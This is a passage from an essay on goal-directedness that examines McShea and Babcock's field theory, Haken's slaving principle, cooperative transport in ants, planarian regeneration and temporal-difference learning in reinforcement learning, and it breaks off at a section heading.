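The biologist Daniel McShea has built a general account of goals on cases like this one, much of it with Gunnar Babcock. In *Teleology*, McShea explains this account, called *field theory*, in which every goal-directed system consists of a small entity moving inside a larger field that directs it. The bacterium moves inside a gradient of food, and a homing torpedo inside the sound spreading from a ship. The field is meant to explain both plasticity, because the entity can find its course from anywhere in the field, and persistence, because the field still directs the entity after an accident moves it.

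In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) say that any physical structure that surrounds smaller things can be a field. Light, magnetism, the wall of a balloon, and the laws and habits that govern paying for a pack of gum all qualify. Most fields don't direct anything towards a goal, and the theory concerns those that do. Babcock and McShea present it as a regularity they have noticed in how goal-directed systems work, not as a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for having a goal.

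One of their main examples is the young sunflower, which turns during the day to face the sun. The plant's own mechanisms tilt the stem by making it grow unevenly, but they hold no information about where the sun is. Babcock and McShea report that sunflowers stop moving from east to west in a greenhouse with a fixed light, which is good evidence that light directs the daytime movement. But young sunflowers also swing back overnight and face east before dawn, so an internal clock, set by the light of earlier days, seems to direct some of the movement.

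The other example is a dung beetle that has made a ball of dung and must roll it away before other beetles steal it. The safest course is a straight line, since a beetle that curves round may end up back at the pile. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) describes experiments in which beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight lines, while those fitted with small shields that blocked their view of the night sky lost their way. A beetle that steers by the sky can get back on course each time a pebble knocks it aside. If it instead followed a complete stored sequence of steps, one knock would put every later step off course.

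Babcock and McShea go further and claim that only the field carries information about which way to go. This is nearly true for the bacterium, because the gradient slopes towards the food. The Milky Way, however, doesn't show a beetle which way leads away from the dung. Two beetles leaving the same pile on the same night can take different bearings and use the same sky to hold them, so each beetle sets its own heading. Researchers have identified neurons whose activity correlates with a "celestial snapshot", which suggests that the beetle stores a view of the sky and steers by it.

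### Direction and freedom

McShea calls the influence of a field on what lies inside it *upper direction*, and he explains it with a helium balloon hanging still. Someone takes the balloon between her palms and moves it three centimetres to the left. During the move, an atom inside may go right, since it is constantly colliding with other atoms. Over a longer period, though, its average position will have shifted three centimetres to the left. The shift caused by the balloon is upper direction, and McShea calls the rest of the atom's movement "free". Direction is *lateral* when two things of similar size push each other about, as billiard balls do.

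The helium atom has no goal. McShea holds that a goal-directed system needs both directed and free movement, and *Freedom and purpose in biology* (2016) argues that persistence and plasticity appear when the two are in balance. An entity with too little direction just drifts, while one with no freedom never strays and so has nothing to correct. The swimming bacterium has both, since its tumbles are random and the gradient only makes some runs slightly longer than others. Strictly speaking, though, an entity only has to be *able* to stray. A torpedo on a perfect course would still turn back if something knocked it off course.

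Freedom in this sense is compatible with deterministic physics. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, point out that even if every collision inside the balloon were fully determined, the atoms would still be free *with respect to the balloon*, because its position doesn't fix theirs. They think goals need this freedom because trying implies that one might fail. For example, lions miss gazelles more often than they catch them, and squirrels eat most acorns.

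Fields can also lie inside other fields. The surrounding muscle tissue directs a muscle cell in an embryo, the developing leg directs the tissue, and the womb directs the whole embryo. (Cells often produce the chemical gradients that then direct them.) A structure can therefore act as a field for its own parts while a larger field directs it. Similarly, a woman's friends may influence what she does this week, while the national economy influences all of them over a decade.

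McShea and Babcock (2024) argue in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* that "direction from above" involves no cause beyond ordinary mechanism, contrary to what some critics might suspect. In their view, fields are as physical as gears, and they add the relation of being *inside* something to the usual picture of a mechanism. A mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until its owner resets it, but a watch within range of a phone's Bluetooth signal corrects itself wherever its owner goes, provided its parts work. McShea doesn't mind if a reductionist treats such direction as shorthand for many small interactions.

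McShea argues that a bacterium can move toward food without any influence from the future, because the field already extends over all the places the bacterium may reach. The slope it will meet in five minutes already exists a little further on. The field's extent in space therefore explains why the bacterium can look as if its destination were pulling it forward from the future.

The claim is right about the bacterium, but a large field must also last at least as long as the journey or renew itself along the way. A drop of sugar that disperses after two minutes can guide the cell for only two minutes, however far it spread. The field must also slope the right way at each point. If there is a small source of food nearby and a large one further off, a cell that can only follow the local slope may stay at the small one. A short-span process can therefore travel a long way up a field, but it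 can't go back down to reach somewhere better.

### The marble and the mosquitoes

If being inside a field produces goal-directedness, then the marble in a bowl, which Nagel wanted to exclude, seems to have a goal. Bedau calls this sort of difficulty the "equilibrium problem". *Goal-directed systems and the good* begins by contrasting a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which is plainly goal-directed, with a pendulum coming to rest, which is not. Bedau thinks the difference has to do with value, specifically the good that the woodpecker's goal does.

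McShea and Babcock accept that the marble is goal-directed, though minimally. They deny that goals begin with life, and they grade systems by how many nested levels they have and how many such nested arrangements operate side by side. The marble has one level, a solid object in a gravitational field. A beetle has a system for steering by the sky, presumably others for avoiding obstacles and detecting mates, and many more for growth and repair. They compare the marble to a tent and the beetle to a suburban house. Both shelters keep the rain off, but the house is also divided into rooms, which contain drawers.

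Such a scale avoids an arbitrary line, and it would suit research on how life arose from simpler chemistry. But counting levels doesn't measure how much a thing is aiming at something. Replacing the marble with a hollow ball that contains a working clock would add levels, but the ball would be no more aimed at the bottom of the bowl than the marble was. McShea and Babcock say that only "relevant" levels count, but then we need to know what makes a level relevant to a goal, which is most of what we wanted the theory to explain.

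The tests for whether a goal is real separate the cases better. Saying that the marble wants to reach the bottom adds no predictions to saying that it rolls downhill, and no part of the marble could be altered to send it up the side instead. A bacterium does have such parts. If it loses the receptor for one kind of food, it ignores that food but still swims towards others. The marble shows that a thing can be guided, with persistence and plasticity, and still have very little that deserves the name of a goal. This doesn't refute the claim that fields guide things.

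Another objection is that the theory is too broad, since almost anything large can count as a field. Babcock and McShea test it on migrating caribou, which move partly to escape mosquitoes. Mosquitoes are much smaller than caribou and bite individually, so they look like a lateral cause. Babcock and McShea reply that the field is the whole mosquito population, which in the Alaskan Arctic weighs about 96 million pounds at its summer peak and may take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou. The herd is inside this population and moves towards places with fewer mosquitoes, much as a cell moves along a chemical gradient. They add that the concept of a "field" is no more permissive than that of a "mechanism", which scientists already use freely.

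The reply works for the caribou, because the density of insects does form a gradient. It also shows that a defender can nearly always find a field once she knows what an animal does. Babcock and McShea concede that the theory doesn't predict which entities will turn out to be goal-directed. They recommend using it to guide research, by looking for a large external structure that something might be using when it keeps returning to its course. That is sound advice for studying animal navigation, but it would be risky to treat every successful search as further evidence for the theory.

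### Wants as fields

McShea and Babcock extend the theory to human wants, which they don't treat as a wholly separate kind of teleology. A man decides to buy bread. He looks for his car keys, thinks about how much he dislikes them, wonders whether to stop at the car dealer's, and then talks to a friend on the phone for twenty minutes. When he hangs up, he still wants bread and sets off for the bakery. The want changes little and keeps bringing his quick, wandering thoughts back to it.

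Babcock and McShea take the comparison literally. A want would be some large pattern of activity in the brain, and the smaller processes that produce thoughts and movements would lie physically inside it. Part of their argument comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act, so something else must direct it. They also point out that wants change more slowly than thoughts and are hard to alter by will or describe precisely, as one might expect of something large that surrounds us. Some neuroscientists find that the processes behind emotion are spread across wide networks. But Babcock and McShea call their proposal speculative and say that, although nothing in neurobiology contradicts it, positive support is lacking.

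The bread example supports the claim that something in the man lasts longer than his separate thoughts, but not that it surrounds them. The two-wheeled robot headed for a lamp or a door because of a setting in its memory that was much smaller than the robot itself. The setting could redirect the robot after every slip because it stayed the same and was connected to the motors. A want might similarly be a small, lasting state connected to many parts of the brain. To tell the two proposals apart, researchers would have to find out how wants are laid out in neurons. Observing that people return to what they were doing isn't enough.

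Babcock and McShea also place wants inside still larger fields. The smell from a bakery makes many passers-by want bread, and an advertisement does the same to newspaper readers across a city. These influences work only on average, so no advertiser can predict what a given reader will do. The theory can therefore describe how a person's surroundings shift what she wants without implying that they determine it.

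### Goals that give off no signal

A food gradient comes from food, and the sound that guides a torpedo comes from the ship. Some searches have no such source, because the thing sought doesn't exist. In the sixteenth century, expeditions searched South America for El Dorado, a land of gold that was never there, so nothing could spread outwards from it. The explorers still turned back towards where they thought it was after floods and hunger, and they tried several routes.

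Field theory can partly answer this, because Babcock and McShea allow social fields that include people "complete with their various mental states". The rumours, maps and patrons' promises that surrounded the explorers could belong to such a field, which could have directed an expedition whether or not the gold existed. But the rumours and maps directed the explorers because they were *about* a place, not because of their size. A single forged map in a captain's pocket could have had the same effect. Once fields can include representations, the theory no longer competes with the view that a goal is something represented, and it doesn't explain representation itself.

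Bacteria show a simpler version of the problem. *E. coli* swims up gradients of some chemicals that it can't feed on. It can make this mistake without representing food, because its receptors respond to the chemical, and a rise in concentration makes it swim longer before changing direction. In nature, the chemical usually comes with food. A field can therefore reliably guide an entity towards something that was connected with what it needs only in the past.

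The unfinished book is a still harder case. Like El Dorado, it sends out no signals, but the writer's wish to finish it exists now, and so does her contract. On McShea's view, both could count as fields that bring her back to the desk after an interruption, and this explains some of her persistence. But the bacterium's gradient also lets it check, at every point, whether the last few seconds took it closer. The writer's wish to finish is just as strong after a good paragraph as after one she will have to cut, so she can't use it to judge which next step would bring the book nearer to completion. For that, she needs a stand-in for the book, such as her outline or word count, and field theory doesn't explain where such a stand-in comes from.

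### Control from inside

If fields always guide from outside, it is hard to see how anything could direct itself. Babcock and McShea address this in *Agency as Internal Control*, which defines agency as a system's control over itself. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one out, however hard she swims. The other swims out to get away from noisy children. The second swimmer's wish for quiet is outside the motor processes it directs but inside her, whereas the current is outside the first swimmer, so only the second acts as an agent in leaving the shore.

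Anyone who calls a cause "external" therefore needs to say what it is external to. A gradient across an embryo is outside each cell but inside the embryo. McShea and Babcock think that much of the dispute between internal and external theories of purpose comes from leaving this out, and Babcock and McShea hope that specifying it will answer some of the criticisms that Vane-Wright, and Deacon and García-Valdecasas, have made of their view. Specifying it does remove the apparent contradiction, but it also makes the thesis that direction comes from outside less striking, since any part of a system that directs another part is outside that other part. The thesis is still distinctive in claiming that the directing part is larger than the other and surrounds it, but this is the part of the proposal about wants that lacks evidence.

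Babcock and McShea's account of agency leads them to the odd claim that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than in one, because nothing external is directing it. Outside a gradient, it keeps running and tumbling with no overall direction. Moreno and Mossio, who tie agency to self-maintenance, would probably say that it isn't then acting as an agent, because its movements do nothing to keep it alive. Babcock and McShea accept that it will starve, and conclude that organisms do best when they give up some of their agency to their surroundings.

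This fits badly with what they say about control. They hold that A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B, a definition that Dennett attributes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. In their example, a person throws dice in a deterministic world. Her movements determine how the dice land, but she doesn't control the result. Likewise, the internal processes of the bacterium with no gradient determine its path, but it seems to have no control over where it ends up, because it tumbles at random. It does control its flagella, but it also controls them inside the gradient. Removing the gradient takes away an outside influence without giving the cell any new control over where it goes.

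### Whose purpose the field serves

Babcock and McShea consider an organism that moves towards light at one stage of its life and, after a gene changes state, away from the same light at a later stage. They argue that this involves two goal-directed systems, rather than one whose goal the gene has changed from inside. Light directs the movement, and a larger field in the body probably directs the gene. They trace such bodily fields back to natural selection, and so to the surroundings in which the species evolved.

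That may be the correct history of the switch. But if an experimenter flipped it and left the light alone, the organism would turn round. If she moved the lamp instead, the organism would go somewhere else and still be seeking light, or still avoiding it. Where a light-seeking organism goes depends on the light, but the state of the gene determines whether it seeks light at all. So a field can explain how parts that act only over short distances reach a distant place, even though the field doesn't contain the goal that takes them there.

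We can trace the guidance outwards from the cell to the embryo around it, to the womb around the embryo, and to the environment that shaped every organism's ancestors. Babcock and McShea say that none of these larger structures needs to intend anything, just as the night sky guides the beetle without intending to. But someone can also use a field for a purpose. Suppose a baker fits a fan that blows the smell of her bread into the street, and a man on his way home comes in. He wants something to eat and she wants to sell a loaf. If he had just had lunch, he would walk past, and if she no longer cared about sales, she would switch off the fan. The smell would direct him in the same way if it had drifted out through an open window and served no purpose of hers.

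## Coupled parts and the large-scale patterns that direct them

In many composite systems, the parts themselves create the pattern that directs them. Drivers on a busy motorway brake because the car in front has braked, and together they create a jam, which then sets the speed of everyone who reaches it. The jam may last two hours and move backwards for kilometres, although each driver spends only ten minutes in it and responds to little more than the car ahead.

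Parts that act only briefly and over short distances can therefore produce a larger, longer-lasting pattern. But the traffic jam has no goal, and every driver in it wants it to end. We can distinguish such patterns from long-term goals by asking whether the whole system corrects its course towards an outcome that no part can sense.

### The slaving principle

The physicist Hermann Haken developed synergetics, a general theory of how order arises in systems with many parts. In his standard example, the laser, atoms between two mirrors emit light. When the power supply is strong enough, one light wave outgrows the others and the atoms begin to emit in step with it. The atoms produce the wave, which in turn directs them. Haken (2017) calls this relation circular causality in *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?* He calls a slow collective quantity like the wave an *order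 parameter*. The *slaving principle* is that such slow quantities determine what the fast ones do.

Two equations are enough to show it. Let *u* be a slow quantity and *s* a fast one, measure time in seconds, and write u′ and s′ for their rates of change:

u′ = 0.1u − us

s′ = −10s + u²

On its own, *s* would lose almost two-thirds of its value in a tenth of a second, while *u* would take ten seconds to grow by a similar factor. So *u* hardly changes in the time that *s* needs to settle, and *s* settles where its two terms cancel, at about u²/10. Putting that value into the first equation removes *s* altogether:

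u′ ≈ 0.1u − 0.1u³ = 0.1u(1 − u²)

*u* grows when it is between 0 and 1 and shrinks when it is above 1, so it settles at +1 from any positive starting point. It settles at −1 from any negative starting point. If *u* starts at 0.01, it takes a little under a minute to reach 0.9. The fast quantity *s* ends up at 0.1 either way, so nobody could tell from *s* alone which outcome had occurred.

The fast quantity still matters, because *u* would grow without limit without *s*. But disturbing *s* has little effect. Suppose *u* has reached 1 and something raises *s* from 0.1 to 0.5. Within half a second, *s* is almost back to 0.1, and *u* has dipped only to about 0.96. If something lowers *u* to 0.3 instead, *s* drops with it and the two climb back together.

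All this depends on *s* responding much faster than *u*. If we make *s* a hundred times slower, so that s′ = −0.1s + 0.01u², the resting points stay the same, but *s* now lags behind *u*. Starting from 0.01, *u* overshoots to about 1.3, falls below 1, and oscillates before it settles. When *u* passes through 1, it may be rising or falling, depending on *s*, so we can no longer predict its course from *u* alone.

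Haken's *The Role of Synergetics in Science* describes the principle as a theorem that holds close to an instability, and the example shows why. Call the 0.1 in the first equation λ. When λ is below zero, any small *u* dies away. When λ is just above zero, *u* grows, but slowly enough for *s* to keep up. If λ is 10, *u* initially grows as fast as *s* decays, so neither is slower than the other. Haken calls a quantity like λ a *control parameter*, and something outside the system usually fixes it, as the power supply does for a laser.

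A slow pattern of this kind isn't yet a goal, even though *u* has both persistence and plasticity. Read literally, the test counts it as one, since the pair corrects towards +1 and *s* responds the same way to +1 and −1. Passing the test therefore can't be enough for a goal. The test detects that the correction comes from the whole system rather than from a part that has the relevant information. Saying that the system "wants" +1 predicts nothing that one line of algebra doesn't. The system is like the marble in the bowl, but with a second bowl next to it, so if a push carries *u* past zero, *u* moves towards −1 just as steadily.

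### Ants carrying a load

In ants, the collective outcome is obviously useful to the colony. Longhorn crazy ants (*Paratrechina longicornis*) are about three millimetres long, and groups of them carry home food hundreds of times heavier than one ant. In *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals*, Gelblum, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2015) filmed five colonies in Israel carrying rings of breakfast cereal, or silicone rings that smelled of cat food. The rings started 7.5 metres from the nest on average, and the ants carried them across a board about a metre long under the camera.

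The way the ants were spread around the ring had almost no correlation with the direction the ring moved (0.10, where 1 would be perfect), which suggests that they weren't averaging their opinions by each pulling towards where she thought the nest was. There was also no permanent leader, since ants that held on for the whole journey were no better aligned with the ring's motion than ants that came and went.

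The newcomers steered the ring. An ant walking freely knows the way to the nest, and in the few seconds after she took hold, the ring's heading improved by about half a bit of information. Her influence then faded, and Gelblum and colleagues think this is probably because the load gets in the way of her antennae, which these ants rely on more than their eyes. Each newcomer steered for between 5 and 20 seconds, and the researchers estimated from the ants' arrival rate that between 0.35 and 1.4 ants were steering at any time. A journey of many minutes therefore depended on a succession of newcomers who each steered briefly.

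In their model, the other ants need only feel how the load is moving. An ant at the front tends to pull and one at the back tends to lift, and each sometimes switches at random. Because every ant feels the total force of all the others, the pressure to conform grows with the size of the group. In a small group, random switching makes the load wander. A large group keeps moving in the same direction, and an informed newcomer has little effect. One informed ant has the greatest effect at sizes in between, which in simulations meant rings about a centimetre in size, also typical of the prey these ants carry. Later experimenters replaced the newcomer with a robot that nudged a hinged load with forces of the size that ants produce. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* reports that reversing the load took the force of two or three ants.

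Two experiments by Gelblum and colleagues bear on whose goal it is to reach the nest. In the first, they lifted the ring, with its carriers still attached, onto a clean board with no free ants nearby. The group kept carrying the ring but no longer headed for the nest. It held one direction for a while, then drifted into another. Lifting alone didn't cause this, because groups put back on the original board headed for the nest again. Evidently, the carriers can keep moving together in one direction for some time, but they need fresh ants to keep directing them to the nest.

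In the second, the researchers put a U-shaped block in the way. A slit let single ants through but not the load, so the carriers had to back up five centimetres, away from the nest, to get round. Groups carrying a ring of 1 cm radius got round it with help from informed newcomers, but groups carrying a ring of 4 cm radius, which has room for over 100 ants, did not. There were only eleven trials, but the difference was clear and the model had predicted it.

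The ants can also get round an obstacle they don't sense. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) describes how a blocked load stops heading for the nest and swings from side to side along the obstacle until it clears the end. Two tendencies are enough to produce this motion. Some ants pull towards the nest, and others pull whichever way the load is already moving. Feinerman, who leads the research group, says in an article on the European Union's research site CORDIS that ants would still get stuck in dead ends if they relied only on this collective motion, and that individual ants then free the load.

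By this test, the group corrects for an obstacle that no carrier needs to detect. But some of its members can locate the nest it is heading for, and the clean board shows how much the group depends on them.

### A memory that no single ant has

A harder puzzle shows what the group itself contributes. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave ants and people the same task at different scales, which was to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The most obvious move, pushing the long end of the T into the first slit, leads to a dead end. For the ants, the T smelled of food and the nest lay beyond the second slit.

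The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) compares ants working alone, in groups of about seven, and in groups of about 80 with people working alone, in groups of six to nine, and in a group of 26. Some of the human groups had to wear masks and sunglasses and couldn't speak or gesture, so that, like the ants, they could communicate only by pulling.

Very few single ants solved the puzzle. Small groups solved it about half the time and large groups always did, given enough attempts, according to Marco Giancotti's blog post *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*. People did better on average, but working in groups didn't help them in the same way. As Giancotti reads the charts, about 60 per cent of people working alone succeeded in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with 17 per cent of silent groups and 75 per cent of groups that could talk.

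Dreyer and colleagues attribute the ants' improvement to a short-term memory held in the group's ordered state. When 80 ants pull one way, a few ants changing direction can't turn the load, so it keeps moving the same way for longer than any ant could manage alone. When the load hits a wall, it slides along the wall until it reaches an opening. A small group moves erratically and returns to the same dead ends. To check the explanation, the researchers simulated ants that pull towards the nest for about ten seconds after taking hold and then follow the motion of the load. The simulated groups performed much like the real ones, although no simulated ant had any information about the shape of the puzzle.

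This can fairly be called memory, in the modest sense in which *E. coli* has memory, because the load's current motion reflects its recent motion and affects what happens next. This memory holds only a direction, not a map or a destination. The Weizmann Institute's statement that the ants acted in "a calculated and strategic manner" goes too far, since simulated ants do as well without calculating anything.

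Persistence explains why large groups did best here and worst at the U-shaped block. In the puzzle, a load that keeps moving slides along a wall to the next opening. Inside the U, the way out is backwards, so a group that keeps pressing forwards stays where it is. The usefulness of the collective memory therefore depends on the layout of the walls. A planner who understood the task would know when to stop pushing, but nothing in the group does this job.

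### Traces left in the world

Each carrier influences the others by moving the load, which they all feel. Biologists use the term *stigmergy* for this kind of coordination, in which individuals change their surroundings and respond to changes that others have made. *Multi-robot replication of ant collective towing behaviours* applies the term to the load itself, but more familiar examples are the scents and structures that animals leave behind. These traces can outlast the act that made them, so a later individual can continue the work without having met the earlier one.

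Ants that aren't carrying the load mark the ground near it with scent. *A locally-blazed ant trail achieves efficient collective navigation despite limited information* describes these marks as a trail that changes from moment to moment and directs only the next step. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025) discovered a second effect of the scent when they noticed ants carrying gravel out of the way of a load that hadn't arrived yet (*Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*).

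The researchers replaced the gravel with beads and recorded 292 removals. The ants mostly took beads about four centimetres from the food, on the side facing the nest, and dropped them about five centimetres further on, out of the load's path. Clearing the path was useful, since a large load took a median of 13 seconds to pass through an empty corridor and 182 seconds when the ants first had to clear about 70 beads. The ants also cleared selectively. They removed 259 beads in four trials with one large piece of food, but only 12 in six trials with the same food in crumbs, which an ant can carry over beads without help.

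All of this looks like foresight, so Fonio and colleagues investigated what individual ants knew. Only eight of the 18 clearers they tracked in one trial had touched the food. Scent started the clearing. In 70 of 72 cases where an ant removed her first bead, another ant had laid a scent mark within two centimetres during the previous two seconds. Once an ant had started, she no longer needed a mark for each bead, and one ant removed 64 in a row.

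The researchers then tried tuna oil, which makes ants lay a lot of scent but doesn't need to be carried. The ants still cleared beads. Normally, ants leave scent marks much more often when returning from a large item (77 per cent did) than from crumbs (24 per cent did), so clearing happens mainly when it will help, without any ant needing to know what it is for.

Fonio and colleagues conclude that the goal-directedness belongs to the group. This case meets the test better than steering does, because no clearing ant needs to sense the load, let alone a clear route. It is less certain whether the group *corrects* towards a clear route. The marks follow the load, so if the load took a different path, the clearing would presumably move too. But the ants cannot tell whether the beads they removed had been in the way, and with the tuna they kept removing beads needlessly. They respond to a sign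 that has usually accompanied a heavy load, as a bacterium may swim towards a chemical that has usually accompanied food.

### Cells and the shape of a worm

The biologist Michael Levin, at Tufts University, compares agents by their *cognitive light cone*, the extent in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. A single cell may regulate little beyond its own chemistry, and only over a short time. Levin argues that when cells join into a tissue, the tissue can pursue a goal as large as the shape of a limb. The cone, unlike span, is defined only for a system with a goal, so we have to establish that the system has a goal before we can say how large its cone is.

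Levin's best evidence comes from planarians, small flatworms that can regrow from pieces. A fragment rebuilds whatever is missing and resizes what is left, producing a complete, correctly proportioned worm. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* treats the normal anatomy as a setpoint, like the temperature set on a thermostat, and argues that experience can rewrite it. It also gives the example of deer. If an antler is wounded at a certain point, the antlers of later years grow an extra branch there, even though the wounded antler has fallen off.

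In the planarian experiments, Levin's team cut pieces from the trunks of worms and briefly exposed them to octanol, which blocks *gap junctions*. These are channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions and small molecules, and they help maintain a pattern of voltages across the body. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at both ends, and most of the others grew into worms that looked normal. When the team cut the normal-looking worms again, in plain water, about a quarter of those pieces also grew two heads. Before the second cut, these worms had matched untreated ones in tissue structure, stem cells and the activity of key genes, but their pattern of voltages was different. Tufts University's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms’ regenerative body plan after injury* (2017) calls this difference a "hidden code".

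The drug could not still have been acting, either. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that octanol is undetectable after a worm has spent a few hours in clean water, and that it doesn't alter the genes. Yet *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes how two-headed worms keep producing two-headed worms when they are cut. A treatment that changed the voltages back restored one-headed regeneration.

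A flatworm is perhaps a thousand times as long as one of its cells, and no cell can sense how many heads the worm has. Yet the worm returns to a definite shape after a great variety of cuts. It passes the test much more strongly than the ants do, because its cells rebuild that shape without direction from an informed newcomer from outside. The experiments also meet part of the causal test, because changing the pattern of voltages changed what the worm grew into without changing its genes.

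I doubt, however, that the brief block rewrote a target. If it had set the target to two heads, all the treated worms should have grown two, and if it had left the target at one, none should have grown two after the drug was gone. A one-in-four chance of two heads, which recurs at the next cut, fits better with a system that has two resting states and has moved close to the boundary between them. The quantity *u* behaves like that when it starts near zero, where small disturbances determine whether it ends at +1 or −1. The worms that had already grown two heads fit the idea of a new target better, because they reliably reproduce their shape.

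Some of the same researchers have explained regeneration without mentioning a target. In *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*, Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019) modelled *morphogens*, substances whose concentration indicates roughly where in the body a cell is. If the body carries morphogens in a set direction as well as letting them diffuse, their concentration gradients re-form in pieces of almost any size. The model predicts what fraction of fragments from a given region of the body will grow abnormally after a given treatment, and its predictions were accurate for new cuts the researchers then made. Each cell in such a model responds to a local concentration that stands in for its position in the whole body.

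A system can have both a mechanism and a goal, as a thermostat does, but the mechanism changes what the goal is useful for. "It will grow back into a whole worm" is by far the shorter way to predict the result of an ordinary cut. The goal can't be used to predict how many fragments will go wrong, or where, but the gradients can.

*Biological agency*, a critical review of attempts to explain living things by their agency, rejects the goal reading more broadly. It argues that the capacity for goal-directed behaviour explains nothing in biology, that natural selection explains the capacity, and that talk of agency has produced no testable predictions. A worm could still have a goal if the first two points are true, since natural selection could have given it one. The third point is a fair challenge. Searching for a rewritable setpoint did lead Levin's team to look for a lasting change in worms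 that seemed normal, but someone thinking only of circuits with two stable states would also have had reason to look for it.

One result fits the goal interpretation better. In another flatworm, *Girardia dorotocephala*, a brief octanol treatment made some fragments grow heads shaped like those of other species. Over the following weeks, the worms reshaped these finished heads into the form normal for their own species, without being cut again. A process that only completed the growth started by the wound would have stopped at the wrong head.

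### Accepting strain for a later gain

None of these cases shows how much the whole does beyond what its parts would do if each followed its own interest. Richard Watson proposes a way to measure this in an essay in *Biological Theory*. Parts that influence one another often can't all have what they favour, and he calls these conflicts *frustrations*. In his account, a whole has agency of its own to the extent that it resolves frustrations that its parts can't. To do so, it sometimes has to go through a period of greater strain to reach a state with less.

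Four parts are enough for an illustration. Each can be up or down, and each pair would "prefer" to match. A mismatch between A and B costs 3 units of strain, and so does one between C and D. Any other mismatch costs 1. Suppose A and B are up while C and D are down. The strain is 4, one unit for each of the four mismatched pairs. If C changes alone, it now matches A and B, which saves 2, but it has broken with D, which costs 3:

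4 → 5 → 0

In the last step, D changes too. If each part changes only when doing so immediately reduces the strain, C never changes and the strain stays at 4, because it has to rise to 5 before it can fall to 0.

One could measure this by starting the parts in each of the 16 possible arrangements and recording the strain left once they stop changing. If the parts take turns in random order and accept only immediate improvements, they end with a strain of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. A system that always reached 0 would average 2 units less strain than one whose parts choose this way. Watson describes the quantity to be measured as the system's competency at solving such problems.

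Random shaking could also get the parts over the barrier, much as heat lets the atoms in a metal escape from a poor arrangement before it cools, so crossing the barrier is not enough to show patience. Watson therefore asks where the competency comes from. One way it can belong to the system, rather than to its parts or its designer, is through knowledge that is spread across the system and gained by experience, in the form of changed relations between the parts. These relations can change without a reward for the whole system guiding them. For example, if past episodes had tied C and D so closely that they always changed together, the pair would go from 4 to 0 in one move. That move would be an immediate improvement for the pair, though for C alone it counts as delayed gratification.

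By this measure, the ants that backed five centimetres out of the U-shaped block did something that the larger, more orderly groups could not. They gave up progress towards the nest to make more of it later. But informed newcomers helped them, and the carriers' rules had not changed, so little of the competency would belong to the group in Watson's sense. In the flatworms, by contrast, a brief episode did change the relations between cells, and that change affected how the worms regrew long afterwards, but growing a second head hardly seems a better solution to any problem. To apply the measure to flatworms, biologists would need to know what counts as strain for a cell, and whether a worm rebuilding its head passes through states that are worse for its cells than the ones it left.

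## Value estimates and targets that turn a distant goal into a next step

In Watson's example of four linked parts, C never changed, because the first change would have raised the strain. A part that always takes the best-scoring available option can still accept an immediate loss like this if the scores include later results. Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, which trains programs with numerical rewards, build such scores.

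Suppose a program moves along a chain of states from A to B to C and then to a goal. Only the last step, from C to the goal, earns a reward, which is 10. At A, the program can also take a reward of 5 and stop. A reward counts for 0.9 as much for each step that the program has to wait for it, a factor known as the *discount*. The *value* of a state is the discounted reward that the program will collect from there if it chooses well:

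V(C) = 10

V(B) = 0.9 × 10 = 9

V(A) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

The step from A to B brings no immediate reward, but B is worth 9, so the step scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is higher than the alternative's 5. The program compares only these two scores and looks no further than B. The 9 stored for B stands in for the goal beyond it.

The program's choice depends on its estimate for B. If it wrongly values B at 5, the step to B scores 4.5, so the program takes the 5 and never reaches the goal. Any estimate above about 5.56 leads to the right choice, so the estimate doesn't have to be perfect. The discount also limits how distant a goal the program will pursue. If the goal were eight steps away, the first step would be worth only 4.78 even with perfect estimates, and stopping would be the better choice by the program's own standard.

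### Learning values one step at a time

*Temporal-difference learning* builds these values from short comparisons. After each step, the program takes the reward it has just received, adds the discounted estimate for the state it has reached, and moves its estimate for the state it left towards that sum:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + 0.9 V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the state it left, s′ is the state it reached, r is the reward, and α is a fraction that sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose α is 1 and all the estimates start at 0. On the first trip along the chain, only the estimate for C changes, to 10. On the second trip, B rises to 9, and on the third, A rises to 8.1. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that each update moves value back by only one transition, so learning gets harder as the chain gets longer, partly because small errors add up.

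On the first trip, the estimate for B is still 0, so the program would take the 5 at A and never find the goal. To avoid this, it has to try some steps that look worse or learn from records of trips it didn't make.

A program learning from records can carry a reward back over several recorded steps at once. But if whoever made the records chose badly at some of those steps, those mistakes will lower the program's estimates. Xu and colleagues propose a method that follows the record through an action only if the program rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. It did better on long simulated tasks than methods that use a fixed number of steps, but most of its updates still reached only one or a few steps ahead.

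Stored values can also stay high after the reward they came from has dropped. Suppose the reward at the goal falls from 10 to 2, so stopping for 5 is now better. The program's stored value for B is still 9, so it sets out again. That trip lowers the value of C to 2, the next lowers the value of B to 1.8, and the program doesn't stop until its third visit to A. It would fail Dickinson's test at first, because it would keep working for a reward that was no longer worth the trip. The goal's current reward affects this program's choices over several trips, but not within a single one.

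The writer can't learn the value of a half-finished book in this way from the book itself, because she writes it only once. Her sense of whether a chapter is going well has to come from earlier books or someone else's judgement.

### Rewards that carry the long view

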